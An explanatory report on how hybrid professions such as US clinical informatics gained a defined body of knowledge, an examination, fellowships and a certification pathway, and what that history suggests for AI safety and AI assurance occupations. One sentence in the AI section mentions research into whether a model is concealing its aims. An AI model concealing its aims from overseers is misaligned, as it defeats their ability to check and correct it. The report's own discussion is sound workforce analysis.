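# How hybrid technical professions form, and what that suggests for building an AI safety workforce

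## What is a hybrid profession, and which AI jobs might become one?

A profession is an occupation that controls a body of expert knowledge, decides who is qualified in it, and has the public's trust or the law's permission to do certain work. Medicine and law are the usual examples. A hybrid profession is one whose members must combine a technical field with another domain. Medical physicists combine physics with treating patients, and clinical informaticians combine computing with medicine. These jobs tend to start informally, when someone trained in one field learns enough of another to do work that neither field teaches. Some later gain training programmes, examinations and legal standing, while others stay informal for decades. Most jobs in AI safety are still at the informal stage.

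### A physician who builds prescribing alerts

A physician might spend part of the week designing the prescribing alerts in a hospital's electronic health record. When a colleague orders a drug, the software checks the order and the patient's record against a set of rules and shows a warning if, for example, the drug is a duplicate or a blood test is missing. The rules identify drugs using value sets, which are lists of codes that stand for a clinical idea such as "beta-blockers".

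Keeping such lists takes clinical knowledge, though it looks like clerical work. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases in which alerts went wrong because of the route by which a drug enters the body. Cyclosporine, swallowed or given into a vein, suppresses the immune system of transplant patients, and doctors must monitor its level in the blood. It also comes as eye drops for dry eyes, which release very little of the drug into the bloodstream, yet one alert recommended blood monitoring for patients who used only the drops. In another case, a reminder failed to appear. Several organisations had counted timolol eye drops, a glaucoma treatment, as beta-blockers, so doctors were not reminded to prescribe a proper beta-blocker to heart patients who used the drops.

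A programmer with no medical training has little reason to doubt a list like that, because every code on it matches the right ingredient. RxNorm, a standard drug vocabulary, also classifies drugs by ingredient, regardless of route. A physician would see at once that eye drops do not protect the heart, but would probably not know that the software adds new products to the list automatically. Varenicline, for example, had been a smoking-cessation pill since 2006, and in 2021 it also came out as a nasal spray for dry eyes. The software automatically added the spray to one organisation's list of smoking-cessation drugs, so the alert stopped firing for smokers who used it. One of Wright's co-authors found the mistake after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray.

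No single technical rule fixes this. Another organisation set its system to ignore duplicates whenever two drugs were given by different routes, which is sensible for an antifungal shampoo and an antifungal pill. The system then gave no warning when a doctor prescribed an injectable anticoagulant to a patient already taking an oral one. Someone has to decide drug by drug and know how the software will apply each decision.

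Bad alerts also take up prescribers' attention. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, an evaluation at one large teaching hospital, found that prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions. An override does not prove the alert was wrong, but pharmacists made a recommendation in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, which suggests most overrides were reasonable.

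A hospital can also use a committee instead of a hybrid professional. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, the people interviewed about running the alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston were two pharmacists, two nurses, two practising physicians and a member of the information systems staff. A committee is always an alternative to a hybrid profession, and it spares everyone a second education. But its members still need to know enough about one another's fields to notice a problem like the nasal spray, and it is hard to tell from outside who does. Wright and colleagues call the people who do this work "CDS developers" (for clinical decision support) and "knowledge engineers", but an employer can infer very little from these titles about what the holder had to learn.

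### Licence, certificate, accreditation

Credentials exist to help an employer answer that question. The terms for them are easy to confuse, but a US physician's career shows how they differ.

Licensure is the legal permission a person needs to do certain work. A physician needs a licence from the state to practise medicine. That licence covers medicine in general and is not evidence of skill with software.

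A professional body certifies that a person has met its standard, usually by examination. Certification is voluntary unless a law or an employer requires it. The American Board of Preventive Medicine examines physicians in clinical informatics, which US medicine has recognised as a subspecialty since 2011. A physician who fails that examination keeps their state licence and may continue to build alerts in electronic health records.

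Accreditation is official recognition that an organisation is competent. For example, the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) accredits the programmes where physicians train, not individual physicians. The Law Society in England uses the term more loosely, offering family lawyers "individual accreditations" that are certificates in the sense used here.

Occupational closure means restricting entry to an occupation by requiring degrees, examinations, licences or membership. Medicine is closed to anyone without a state licence. The informatics certificate restricts entry very little by itself, but would do so much more if hospitals stopped hiring alert designers without it.

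*Professional Licensure Organizational Behavior and the Public Interest* describes licensing, certification and accreditation as parts of one credentialing system, each of which the professions have traditionally sought to control exclusively. People have long disagreed about whether this control is good for the public. Defenders argue that only experts can judge experts and that a service ethic keeps them honest. Critics include the sociologist Magali Larson, who, according to Estabrook's *The Growth of the Profession*, saw professionalism as an attempt to turn scarce knowledge and skill into social and economic rewards. The same examination can both let experts judge competence and help a profession secure those rewards.

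### Wilensky's sequence

How does an occupation get from an informal job to a licence? The American sociologist Harold Wilensky gave the best-known answer. Wilensky (1964), in *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, went through the histories of eighteen occupations and found a typical order of events:

1. People start doing the work full time.
2. They set up a training school, which, if it did not begin in a university, finds its way into one within a few decades.
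3. Teachers and activists form an association, local at first and then national.
4. The association campaigns for legal protection of the work or the title.
5. The occupation adopts a formal code of ethics.

Along the way, members of the occupation decide what their core task is and hand the rest down. In a passage quoted by Trappenburg and Noordegraaf in *Fighting the Enemy Within?*, Wilensky called this a "pecking order of delegation", in which doctors pass work to nurses, nurses to aides, and aides to ward helpers.

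The main theme of Wilensky's article was that very few occupations would reach the authority of medicine or law, partly because of the kind of knowledge they use. Looking back in *This Week's Citation Classic*, Wilensky (1980) called this point about knowledge the article's most original idea and regretted that readers had mostly overlooked it. An occupation has a weak claim to exclusive work if its knowledge is so general that laymen feel they already have it, or so specific that someone can easily program it. The best base lies between the two and includes things that people learn only from supervised practice.

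By this account, the prospects for a job between two established fields are fairly discouraging. The first step is full-time work, and a physician who builds alerts one day a week has not reached it. If the job does become full time, its practitioners will need their own school and association, which means persuading people to leave the ones they already belong to. Most such jobs will probably get only partway to becoming professions. Trappenburg and Noordegraaf note that social work, nursing and teaching never gained the status of medicine, and that scholars often call them semi-professions. Wilensky expected newer occupations to mix professional and bureaucratic habits. Among the 490 professors, lawyers and engineers he studied, working in a bureaucracy seemed to weaken the ideal of service more than it threatened autonomy. That finding is relevant to anyone whose job is to find fault with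 an employer's product.

### Abbott's competition for jurisdiction

The main criticism of the sequence is that it follows one occupation at a time and ignores competition between occupations for the same work. Andrew Abbott, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, made this case in *The System of Professions* (1988). *Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice?* restates Abbott's view that treating professionalisation as a uniform process is misleading because the histories vary too much. Wilensky had also seen this variation and attributed it to power struggles common to all occupations, but Abbott made those struggles central to his account.

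Jurisdiction is an occupation's accepted claim to a particular kind of work. The claim rests on abstract knowledge that lets members "classify a problem, reason about it, and take action on it", as Abbott puts it (quoted in *Muscling in and Making Space*). Occupations press their claims in the legal system, with the public and in the workplace. New technology creates work that no occupation has claimed yet, or weakens an occupation's existing claim.

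In an earlier study, *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986), Abbott examined lawyers' complaints about unqualified people doing legal work, in England from 1870 to 1940 and in two American states from 1910 to 1950. The American lawyers competed chiefly with corporations and the English lawyers with the state, a contrast that a list of schools and associations would not show. Abbott used it to explain differences between the two professions that remain today.

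Full control of a field is scarce, so most contests end in a compromise. Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues (2011), in *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries*, set out Abbott's five kinds:

- Subordination, where one profession controls the work and others do parts of it under its direction.
- Intellectual jurisdiction, where a profession keeps control of the knowledge but lets others practise.
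- Division of labour, where two professions each take a part, as equals who depend on each other.
- Advisory jurisdiction, the weakest form, where a profession may interpret or partly modify what another does within its own territory.
- Client differentiation, where different groups serve different clients.

Kroezen and colleagues then used the scheme to sort 124 publications on nurse prescribing, which seven of the countries they covered already allowed. In some countries nurses prescribed drugs independently, and so shared full jurisdiction with doctors, which Abbott thought very rare. In others they prescribed only under supervision. The outcome depended a good deal on who wanted the change and why. Nurses seemed to gain wider rights where the push came from a wish for efficiency.

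Abbott's account suggests that what happens to a job between two fields depends on whether either field wants the work. A new occupation can claim work that physicians and software engineers both ignore, but if one of them wants it, the job will more likely become a specialty within the stronger field or a subordinate trade. The informatics certificate fits this account, since it belongs to medicine and does not cover the pharmacists and programmers who do similar work.

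Abbott's theory is better at explaining than at predicting. A review of his book, also called *The system of professions*, concludes that the theory can indicate where occupations will clash but not which will win. Schönfelder and Nilsen (2016), in *An ideal-typical model for comparing interprofessional relations and skill mix*, found no testable measures for the concept of jurisdiction, so they had to add six of their own to compare health systems. Wilensky's steps are cruder but easy to check. It seems best to use them as a checklist, without expecting them to occur in order, and to ask Abbott's question about rivals at each step.

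### Two kinds of AI work

"AI safety" covers at least two occupations that differ in what people do each day, who pays them and what they produce.

AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Their work includes alignment (getting a system to pursue what people intend), interpretability (working out from a model's internals how it produces its answers) and evaluating models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone break into computer networks. They work at AI companies, universities, non-profit organisations and a few government institutes. They produce new knowledge in the form of papers, training methods and tests that others can run.

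AI assurance is measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system can be trusted. It produces a judgement about a particular system for someone deciding whether to buy, use or allow it. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study based on interviews with 15 practitioners and experts, lists assurance practices including impact assessments before a system goes into use, red teaming (attacking a system to find its harmful outputs), and audits of accuracy, bias or legal compliance. The developer may do this work itself, which is first-party assurance, or contract an outside firm to do it, which Groves and colleagues call second-party assurance. Third-party assurance is done by people independent of the organisation they assess, and Groves and colleagues reserve the term for reviewers who have no contract with that organisation. They acknowledge that the line between second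 and third party blurs in practice.

A safety researcher might study whether any method can reveal that a model is concealing its aims, and could publish the finding that none can yet. An auditor might check whether a particular hiring tool treats men and women alike, for a client who needs an answer about that tool.

Assurance and safety research overlap in the work of people who evaluate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Groves and colleagues included second- and third-party model evaluators among the assurance people they interviewed, but testing for dangerous capabilities is also a standard branch of safety research. An evaluator may invent a test and, a few months later, use it to advise on a release. This is awkward because an auditor normally checks a system against a standard that others have already agreed on.

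Assurance looks like a full hybrid. The interviewees agreed that practitioners need technical knowledge, legal fluency and risk management experience, but disagreed about how much of each. Lawyers, risk managers and engineers can therefore each claim part of the work, as Abbott's theory describes. Wilensky's warning about narrow knowledge also applies to assurance. Groves and colleagues mention AI-powered "compliance dashboards" that gather a company's data and write the compliance report automatically.

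Safety research is harder to classify. Interpretability is arguably a specialty within machine learning, since it doesn't require a second field. Testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen clearly requires either a biologist who understands models or, again, a committee. The field may therefore contain several candidate professions, or none. A single "AI safety" credential would face the other problem Wilensky warned about, knowledge too general to support a claim to professional status.

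### Five parts to compare

Five things are worth looking for in any of these occupations:

1. Defined knowledge, meaning a published statement of what a practitioner must know. In US medical specialties this is the core content, from which people build curricula and examinations.
2. Training that a newcomer can enter on purpose, as opposed to drifting in from a neighbouring job.
3. A test of competence, which some people fail.
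4. A body that runs the test and has enough standing for outsiders to accept its verdict.
5. Someone who must hire or heed the qualified, such as a hospital, a regulator or a customer who will not buy without a signature. An occupation can build everything else on this list by itself, but this part depends on other people. The practitioners whom Groves and colleagues interviewed expected regulation and market demand to do most of the work of turning AI assurance into a profession.

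## How did clinical informatics become a recognised medical subspecialty?

Clinical informatics gained a published statement of its knowledge in 2009, official recognition as a subspecialty in 2011 and an examination in 2013. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) began campaigning for all three in 2005, when physicians had already been writing software for hospitals for about forty years.

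### Informatics before 2005

In the 1960s only large hospitals could afford computers, and physicians at some of them built clinical systems. Homer Warner's group at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City developed mathematical methods of diagnosis and a clinical information system called HELP. At Massachusetts General Hospital, Octo Barnett's group developed MUMPS, a programming language that most commercial health records are still built on, according to the review *Neonatal informatics*. In the 1970s Edward Shortliffe, who would later run the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), built a program at Stanford that advised doctors on treating infections.

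These were research projects, and the training around them mostly produced researchers. The US National Institutes of Health has funded this training since 1972, chiefly through the National Library of Medicine, according to *Clinical Informatics* (Detmer and Shortliffe, 2014). An annual symposium on computers in medical care began in 1977, and in the late 1980s it merged with two societies to form AMIA, which admitted nurses, pharmacists and computer scientists as well as physicians. So the field had schools and a national association, two of the steps in Wilensky's sequence, and by 2004 it had a code of ethics, which Wilensky placed last. But hospitals had no way to tell a competent practitioner from an enthusiast.

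*Clinical Informatics Board Specialty Certification for Physicians* (Gundlapalli et al.) cites a 1985 paper in which Kunstaetter urged doctors to make informatics a specialty of their own, warning that staying out would be like leaving radiology to physicists. Kunstaetter was claiming jurisdiction, in Abbott's sense, a quarter of a century before anyone in the United States secured it.

According to *Five Years of Clinical Informatics Board Certification for Physicians* (Lehmann, Gundlapalli and colleagues, 2018), nurses set up an informatics certification process in 1992. American physicians had no equivalent for two more decades.

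The question became more pressing in 2004, when President George W. Bush set a goal that most Americans should have an electronic health record by 2014. Charles Safran, who chaired AMIA's board, responded by calling for one trained physician and one trained nurse in each of the country's nearly 6,000 hospitals. In 2005 AMIA and the association of health records managers held a summit whose participants estimated that more than 50,000 health workers would need some informatics training. Existing academic programmes could not train that many. When AMIA asked the directors of the National Library of Medicine's training programmes, almost none said they had room to expand that far. AMIA started a one-semester course, aiming to reach 10,000 people by 2010, but one course was not enough to train specialists.

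### Why AMIA began with physicians

AMIA's members debated formal training and certification at a town hall meeting, which Gundlapalli and colleagues date to 2005. They agreed that clinical informatics cut across the health professions, but the board chose to start with medicine and address the others later.

Clinical informatics became a recognised medical subspecialty mostly for practical reasons. American medicine already had a procedure for recognising new fields, and employers already understood its certificates. William Hersh, who directed informatics education at Oregon Health & Science University, told Digital Health in *Clinical informatics* (2014) that physicians were "kind of the low-hanging fruit", although they made up only 30% of the students on his programmes.

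Hersh also said AMIA asked for a subspecialty instead of a full specialty because it was "more politically saleable". A subspecialty is a narrower field for a doctor who already holds a specialty certificate, as cardiology is for a specialist in internal medicine. Young doctors could therefore add informatics to a specialty such as surgery or paediatrics, which they would have had to give up if informatics were a full specialty.

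AMIA first had to be accepted as a medical society. In mid-2006 its president, Don Detmer, and John Lumpkin of the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large health charity, met informally with the presidents of several specialty societies, who were enthusiastic but warned that the process would be long. Lehmann and colleagues say AMIA was elected to the Council of Medical Specialty Societies that same year, but Digital Health gives the date as 2007. AMIA was then the only member whose field had no board certification.

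### Writing down what a specialist must know

Before it considers a new subspecialty, the American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS), which approves US medical specialties, wants to see the field's core content and a set of programme requirements for teaching it in fellowships (full-time training after residency). In March 2007 the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation gave AMIA a grant to write both documents. AMIA hired Benson Munger, a former executive director of the American Board of Emergency Medicine, who had recently helped another field through the same process.

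One team met three times between August 2007 and January 2008 to settle the core content. A second team then worked until August 2008 on how to teach it in a two-year fellowship. AMIA's board approved both documents in November 2008, and its journal published them in 2009.

Gardner, Overhage and colleagues (2009), in *Core Content for the Subspecialty of Clinical Informatics*, place the field where clinical care, the health system, and information and communications technology overlap. They divide its knowledge into four categories:

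- Fundamentals, such as the history of informatics, health economics, and how data move between hospitals, public health agencies and researchers.
- Clinical decision making and care process improvement, which covers probability theory, the accuracy of diagnostic tests, the grading of evidence, and the building and upkeep of decision support. The alerts that misread eye drops and nasal sprays belong here.
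- Health information systems, from programming, databases and encryption to interface design, drug and disease vocabularies, and what to do when the system goes down.
- Leading and managing change, which includes negotiation, budgeting, project management and running meetings.

Gardner and colleagues described the elements that different systems share rather than listing particular systems, which change all the time.

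The fourth category is the easiest to challenge because it is the kind of overly general knowledge Wilensky warned about. Any hospital manager could fairly claim to know about motivation or managing meetings. Other professions can claim the first three categories too, since a software engineer knows databases better than most physicians will. The subspecialty's claim rests on the combination. Someone replacing a hospital's records system has to understand the database, the ward round, and why the surgeons are refusing to use the new screens.

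The published document names ten members of the team that drew up this curriculum for physicians, and only four of them held medical degrees. The others included a dentist and several people with research doctorates. Reed Gardner, who chaired the team, is an engineer. More than fifty reviewers commented on the draft.

### Finding a board

AMIA could write a curriculum, but only the 24 specialty boards that make up ABMS could examine doctors for an ABMS certificate, so AMIA needed one of them to adopt the proposal. Several were friendly, and the American Board of Preventive Medicine (ABPM) was the most willing. According to AMIA's announcement of the eventual approval, ABPM agreed in 2009 to sponsor the application and submitted it a year later. The American Board of Pathology then joined as co-sponsor. AMIA collected data on how many physicians were likely to want the certificate.

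Glenn Merchant, ABPM's executive director, gave the board's reasons for the proposal in an interview for InformationWeek's article *Clinical Informatics Poised To Become Medical Subspecialty*. He argued that designing a hospital's information systems required someone who had worked on the wards and in emergency rooms and could tell the designers which tools doctors need to make decisions.

All the other boards had to review the proposal, and they supported it unanimously. The design of the certificate probably explains much of this support, which looks surprising if one expects professions to fight over territory, as Abbott did. A candidate could hold a primary certificate from any of the 24 boards, so a surgeon who qualified in informatics stayed a surgeon, and the surgical board lost no members or work.

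ABMS had gradually allowed more boards to share a subspecialty. In the 1970s each subspecialty belonged to a single board. Geriatric medicine later had two, internal medicine and family medicine, and hospice and palliative medicine had ten co-sponsors. Hersh wrote on his blog, Informatics Professor (2011), that a subspecialty open to physicians from every board was a first for American medicine.

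### The dispute over "clinical"

The application still faced one serious objection, that the work might be technical rather than clinical. ABMS certifies practising doctors, and someone who builds order screens may go weeks without seeing a patient. The ABMS committee on certification debated the question at two meetings in 2011. Detmer and Shortliffe write that only a few years earlier, mentioning informatics among clinicians had raised questions about its "rigor or relevance", and that much of the profession still confused it with information technology.

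AMIA already had an answer because the same problem had come up two years earlier, over training. In mid-2009 a senior official of ACGME, the accreditor of physicians' training programmes, met the directors of informatics programmes. Most fellowships require clinical time, and nobody at the meeting could say what that meant for an informatics fellow. Direct patient care did not work as a standard because the same programme might admit a paediatrician, a radiologist and a surgeon, and it could not offer each of them suitable patients.

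Later that year, ACGME's leaders adopted a wider definition of "clinical". The first part covers physicians who assess individuals or populations, in person or remotely, to diagnose, treat and prevent disease. The second part adds physicians who contribute to care by providing decision support and information systems, or laboratory, imaging and related studies.

The wording grouped people who design prescribing alerts with pathologists and radiologists, whom medicine had long accepted as clinicians even though they work largely from specimens and images, respectively. If a biopsy report counts as clinical work because a doctor will act on it, then an alert that stops a doctor from prescribing the wrong drug has a reasonable claim to count too.

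Shortliffe, by then AMIA's president, went to the 2011 meetings with ABPM's executive director and made three arguments:

1. Several recognised subspecialties already involved little direct contact with patients.
2. Everyone certified in informatics would also hold a certificate in an established specialty.
3. ACGME had already adopted a definition that included informatics.

The first argument was the strongest, because the committee had only to be consistent to accept it. The second shows that informaticians are real doctors, but not that informatics is medical practice, since a surgeon who becomes a hospital's finance director also keeps a surgical certificate. The third carried institutional weight, but ACGME had rewritten its definition largely because informatics fellowships were on the way, so the definition was hardly an independent opinion. Most of what is known about the debate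 comes from AMIA's side, and the sceptics may have had a better case than now appears.

The committee accepted the arguments. The new definition determined who could be certified and trained, but it did not bind the insurers and government programmes that decide which medical work gets paid for.

### Approval in September 2011

InformationWeek reported that the committee recommended the subspecialty on 27 July 2011. The ABMS board gave final approval that September. Hersh wrote in October 2011, in *The Critical Role of Clinical Informaticians*, that the approval came "last month".

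Some later papers, including one by Lehmann and colleagues and a recent review, *Clinical Informatics Education to Advance Learning Health Systems*, date the subspecialty's recognition to 2010. They are almost certainly wrong, because in May 2011 Hersh reported in *Physician Certification in Informatics* that the proposal had received its first reading early that year and that a vote might come in September. ABPM submitted the application in 2010, which may explain the mistake.

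At AMIA's annual meeting that autumn, Shortliffe said that about 90% of recent email seemed to be questions about the subspecialty. AMIA hoped to hold the first examination in autumn 2012, but it took place a year later.

### From core content to examination

ABPM had examined doctors for many years but had no informatics specialists to write the questions, so it convened a committee of 20 experts. AMIA nominated 17 of them and the pathology board nominated three. Christoph Lehmann, a physician at Vanderbilt University, chaired the committee.

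The committee first had to decide how much each subject should count, because the core content listed topics without ranking them. According to Lehmann and colleagues, the examiners gave 10% to fundamentals, 30% to clinical decision making and care process improvement, 40% to health information systems and 20% to leading and managing change. Fundamentals and clinical decision making each had 32 entries in the outline, but the examiners gave clinical decision making three times the weight, so the number of entries did not determine the weights.

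In other ways the outline was more constraining than the core content team had expected. They sensed that it mattered, but did not realise how literally the examiners would use it to build the test. They had written thirty entries on computer systems, networks, security and data, and only three on clinical workflow and quality improvement, even though several of them thought workflow very important. Anyone drafting a first statement of knowledge for a new field should expect that a list volunteers put together in three meetings can determine what people study for a decade.

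The examiners were also told to leave aside the latest developments and test the "basic lasting concepts" of the field. This was sensible, because a question about a particular product or regulation can go out of date before anyone sits the exam. Even so, the field moved so quickly that the committee threw out questions it had accepted in its first round of writing.

The members first trained in question writing. Questions had to concern the practice of informatics, not its history. Each needed one correct answer, about three plausible wrong ones, and a published reference supporting the correct one. Some required candidates to recall a fact, others to interpret a situation or solve a problem. The full committee reviewed every question.

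The resulting exam has 200 multiple-choice questions in four one-hour blocks of 50. Before the first sitting, the committee set the pass mark through a formal exercise. After each sitting, it reviews how every question performed and can drop from the scoring any that were too easy, too hard, or did not separate strong candidates from weak ones. Candidates first sat the exam in October 2013, and in December 455 physicians learned that they had been certified, as Healthcare Innovation reported in *First Physicians Receive Certification in Clinical Informatics Subspecialty* (2013). None of them had needed an accredited fellowship, because a temporary practice pathway admitted people with enough experience.

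A fifth of the exam's marks are for leadership and change management, which multiple-choice questions test badly. A candidate can pick the textbook response to a hostile department head without being able to carry it out. The original content team recognised this difficulty.

AMIA wrote the core content, nominated 17 of the 20 examiners and sold the review course. An AMIA vice-president told Digital Health that the course had no competition and that at least 95% of those who sat the first examination took it. But the examiners had to keep the questions confidential and could not teach to the test, and ABPM, an outside body, ran the examination and made the final decisions. The field was so small that probably few other people could have written the questions.

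### Replacing the original core content

By 2018 the outline was becoming outdated. Hospitals had far more data than in 2008 and were using it for research and for managing whole populations of patients. Fellowship directors also complained that a list of things to know gave them too little help in judging whether a trainee could do the job.

AMIA and ABPM responded with a practice analysis, a standard method in professional testing for working out what practitioners need to know from the work they do. *Domains, tasks, and knowledge for clinical informatics subspecialty practice* (Silverman, Steen and colleagues, 2019) describes the process. Consultants interviewed experienced examiners and teachers and collected job descriptions. Twelve certified informaticians from different specialties and workplaces then spent two days drafting a list of tasks and the knowledge each required, and a second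 panel criticised the draft. In July 2018 the consultants sent a survey to all 1,695 physicians who held the certificate, asking how often they did each task and how important it was.

Only 316 people replied (18.8%), just above the 313 the researchers had calculated they needed. On average, respondents spent 62% of their working time on informatics. The final document lists 5 domains, 42 tasks and 139 statements of knowledge and skill. Its main addition is a domain for data governance and analytics. The task force dropped three statements from the draft, including one on international informatics practices, the only item that most respondents thought unnecessary at the time of certification.

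The survey informed these decisions but did not determine them. On average, respondents did half of the 42 tasks less than "occasionally", but the panels kept all 42. They also kept seven little-used knowledge statements because they expected the related tasks to become common. Silverman and colleagues acknowledge that this is in tension with the principle of testing established knowledge, and they leave it to ABPM to monitor those seven statements. They recommend repeating the exercise every five to seven years.

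ABPM now examines candidates on the new structure, which it publishes in its *Clinical Informatics Content Outline*. The table lists the original areas beside their closest current equivalents.

| Area in the first examination | Weight | Closest current area | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals | 10% | Fundamental knowledge and skills | 20% |
| Clinical decision making and care process improvement | 30% | Improving care delivery and outcomes | 30% |
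| Health information systems | 40% | Enterprise information systems | 15% |
| None | – | Data governance and data analytics | 15% |
| Leading and managing change | 20% | Leadership and professionalism | 20% |

Most of the fall from 40% to 15% came from reclassifying topics, so it overstates any decline in the examination's technical content. Medical vocabularies, messaging standards and basic networks moved from health information systems to fundamentals, and much of the material on handling data moved to the new data domain. Artificial intelligence and machine learning are now two of that domain's 26 topics. The closest equivalent in the 2009 outline was a line on data mining.

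### How much did the HITECH Act matter?

In 2009 Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act, which paid hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic records and use them in approved ways. Clinical informatics became a recognised subspecialty two years later, but the timing alone does not show that the Act caused this.

The HITECH Act could not have started the campaign, because AMIA decided to seek certification in 2005, won its grant in 2007 and approved the core content in November 2008, all before the Act. Bush's 2004 target is a more likely cause of the original push, along with the rise of the chief medical information officer, a senior hospital post that physicians were filling with no agreed qualification. The workforce figure also predates HITECH. When AMIA announced the approval in 2011, Shortliffe cited a need for 50,000 informatics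 professionals over the next decade, about the same as the summit's 2005 figure.

Other countries had also acted without such a law. Gundlapalli and colleagues report that in 1991 Germany approved a supplementary qualification in medical informatics for physicians, which required a year and a half of coursework and practical experience. Belgium followed in 2001 with a title for physicians who specialise in managing health data, which required a year of courses, a year of practice and a dissertation. Gundlapalli and colleagues could not find out how many doctors held either one, so both schemes may be small.

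HITECH more plausibly influenced the later steps. ABPM agreed to sponsor the application in 2009, and the other boards considered it while hospitals across the country were buying records systems with federal money. Detmer and Shortliffe connect physicians' growing acceptance of informatics to that investment. *Neonatal informatics* describes how the incentives led hospitals to install systems quickly without enough trained informaticians to fit them to local ways of working, which made the need for informaticians obvious. Board members who had been through a bad installation may have been easier to persuade, though nobody has shown that this changed a vote. The application might well have succeeded without the Act, perhaps more slowly and with fewer candidates.

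Demand for informatics work does not seem to be enough to produce a certificate for physicians. Gundlapalli and colleagues expected to find one wherever informatics was well established, and checked the websites of 58 national informatics societies. Outside the United States, they found one only on the German and South Korean sites, though some sites would not load or translate, and the Belgian society's site did not mention Belgium's own scheme. Britain, Canada and Australia had certificates for informatics professionals in general but none reserved for physicians. The United States had a society prepared to spend six years on the question, a foundation willing to pay for the paperwork, and a system of medical boards with a procedure for approving new subspecialties.

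## How were clinical informaticians trained and certified, and who paid?

The first certification exam in clinical informatics was held in 2013. ACGME accredited the first fellowships in 2014, and their first graduates took the exam in 2016. Everyone certified before then qualified through the practice pathway, a temporary route that let physicians already working in informatics take the exam without new formal training. ABMS first approved this pathway for five years, but it stayed open for thirteen, and most of the country's certified informaticians qualified through it.

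### Two routes to one examination

Candidates on every route needed a medical licence, a reference from a certified physician and a current certificate in another specialty. Pathologists applied through the American Board of Pathology and everyone else through ABPM.

The fellowship takes 24 months, full time. Chamala, Keefer and colleagues describe one at Children's Hospital Los Angeles in *Achieving ACGME Clinical Informatics Fellowship Accreditation* (2025). Its fellows take a boot camp in programming and databases, then rotate through the systems that run the wards, clinics and laboratories. They work on a decision support tool and train as developers on the hospital's own records software. Research takes 5% of their time in the first year and 30% in the second. They also keep up their original specialty, for which ACGME allows up to a fifth of the week.

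The practice pathway required much less time. According to the American Board of Preventive Medicine, a candidate needed 36 months of informatics work at ten or more hours a week (a quarter of a full-time job), for a total of at least roughly 1,500 hours. The board would not average the hours, so someone who had worked full time in informatics for two years did not qualify, despite having worked more than twice that many hours.

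Candidates could substitute coursework for the required practice. A master's degree in clinical informatics with at least 32 credit hours could satisfy the whole practice requirement, even without a final project. The degree could be earned online, for example through the master's program that Hersh directed at Oregon Health & Science University. AMIA's one-semester course counted for up to three months of practice.

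The board was stricter about what counted as informatics. Advising on order sets while a hospital installed its records system did not count, because a doctor doing that was supplying medical expertise. The board wanted applicants who had made the decisions, and it told them to avoid phrases like "involved in" when they described their work.

Lehmann and colleagues report that the share of practice-pathway applicants who failed to meet the criteria rose every year for the first five years, although the criteria and reviewers stayed the same. Many of those rejected were clinicians who had worked alongside an IT department. The most experienced informaticians probably applied early, leaving later applicants with weaker claims. In 2017, by contrast, the boards rejected only one applicant from the fellowship route, whose programme had not been accredited when they applied.

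### A five-year route that lasted thirteen

The original approval would have ended the practice pathway after 2017. Before then, Health IT Answers' *After 2018* argued that a two-year, on-site fellowship should not be the only way to qualify. ABPM petitioned for more time, and ABMS extended the pathway to 2022.

In March 2022 the American Board of Preventive Medicine (2022) announced a further extension, to 2025, saying the pandemic had made it harder for physicians to meet the eligibility requirements. Its chair, Wendy Braund, added that the extension would increase the number of certified informaticians and give fellowships more time to grow.

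This time the pathway did close. The board stopped counting practice time on 30 June 2025, so a physician who was a month short on that date could not make it up later. Approved applicants have three years to pass, so those approved in 2024 have until the 2026 examination and those approved in 2025 have until the 2027 examination. Anyone else now needs an accredited fellowship. O'Hara's *Letter from the Chair* reports that the board received a record number of clinical informatics applications in the final year.

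The examination figures come from the American Board of Preventive Medicine's *Exam Pass Rates* and cover candidates from both boards. The certificate figures are sums of the two boards' totals in the American Board of Medical Specialties' *ABMS Board Certification Report 2024–2025* (2025).

| Year | Sat the examination | Passed | Pass rate | Certificates issued in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
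| 2017 | 249 | 192 | 77% | 413 |
| 2018 | 206 | 180 | 87% | 174 |
| 2019 | 208 | 167 | 80% | 182 |
| 2020 | 273 | 229 | 84% | 164 |
| 2021 | 401 | 308 | 77% | 238 |
| 2022 | 312 | 228 | 73% | 306 |
| 2023 | 282 | 214 | 76% | 219 |
| 2024 | 378 | 283 | 75% | 222 |
| 2025 | 472 | 343 | 73% | not in the report |

The last column lags behind the others because ABPM appears to date its certificates to the year after the October examination. Most of the 413 certificates from 2017 therefore belong to people who passed in 2016. The boards issued 2,567 certificates between 2015 and 2024, only 202 of them to pathologists.

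Deadlines seem to have prompted more people to take the exam. The number of candidates jumped in 2021, a year before the pathway was due to close, and was highest in 2025. Pass rates have been lower since 2021 than in the three years before.

Fellowships grew quickly during the same period, from four in the first group to 24 recruiting through the national match by the end of 2017 and 57 by early 2022. A 2026 article, *Why do intensive care units in countries without board-certified clinical informatics specialists*, reports more than 60. But the programmes are small, and only 38 of the 273 people who sat the examination in 2020 had completed a fellowship.

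### The programme directors' objection

In February 2022, while the boards were still considering the second extension, seven informaticians asked them to refuse it (Turer, Levy and colleagues, 2022, *An Open Letter Arguing for Closure of the Practice Pathway*). They argued that experienced people had now had ample time to apply, and that the pathway had become a way around fellowship for physicians who did not want to do one. They did not dispute that it had been necessary at the start. One of the seven was Christoph Lehmann, who had chaired the committee that wrote the first examination.

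They argued that informatics, like cardiology, has to be learned under supervision, so a candidate who studies for six months and passes an examination is not ready to practise it safely. They also argued that certifying candidates with weaker training dilutes the value of the certificate, and that an easier and cheaper route draws good applicants away from fellowships. Finally, they pointed out that the boards had said in writing for almost a decade that fellowship would become the standard, and that people had chosen fellowships and hospitals had set them up on that understanding.

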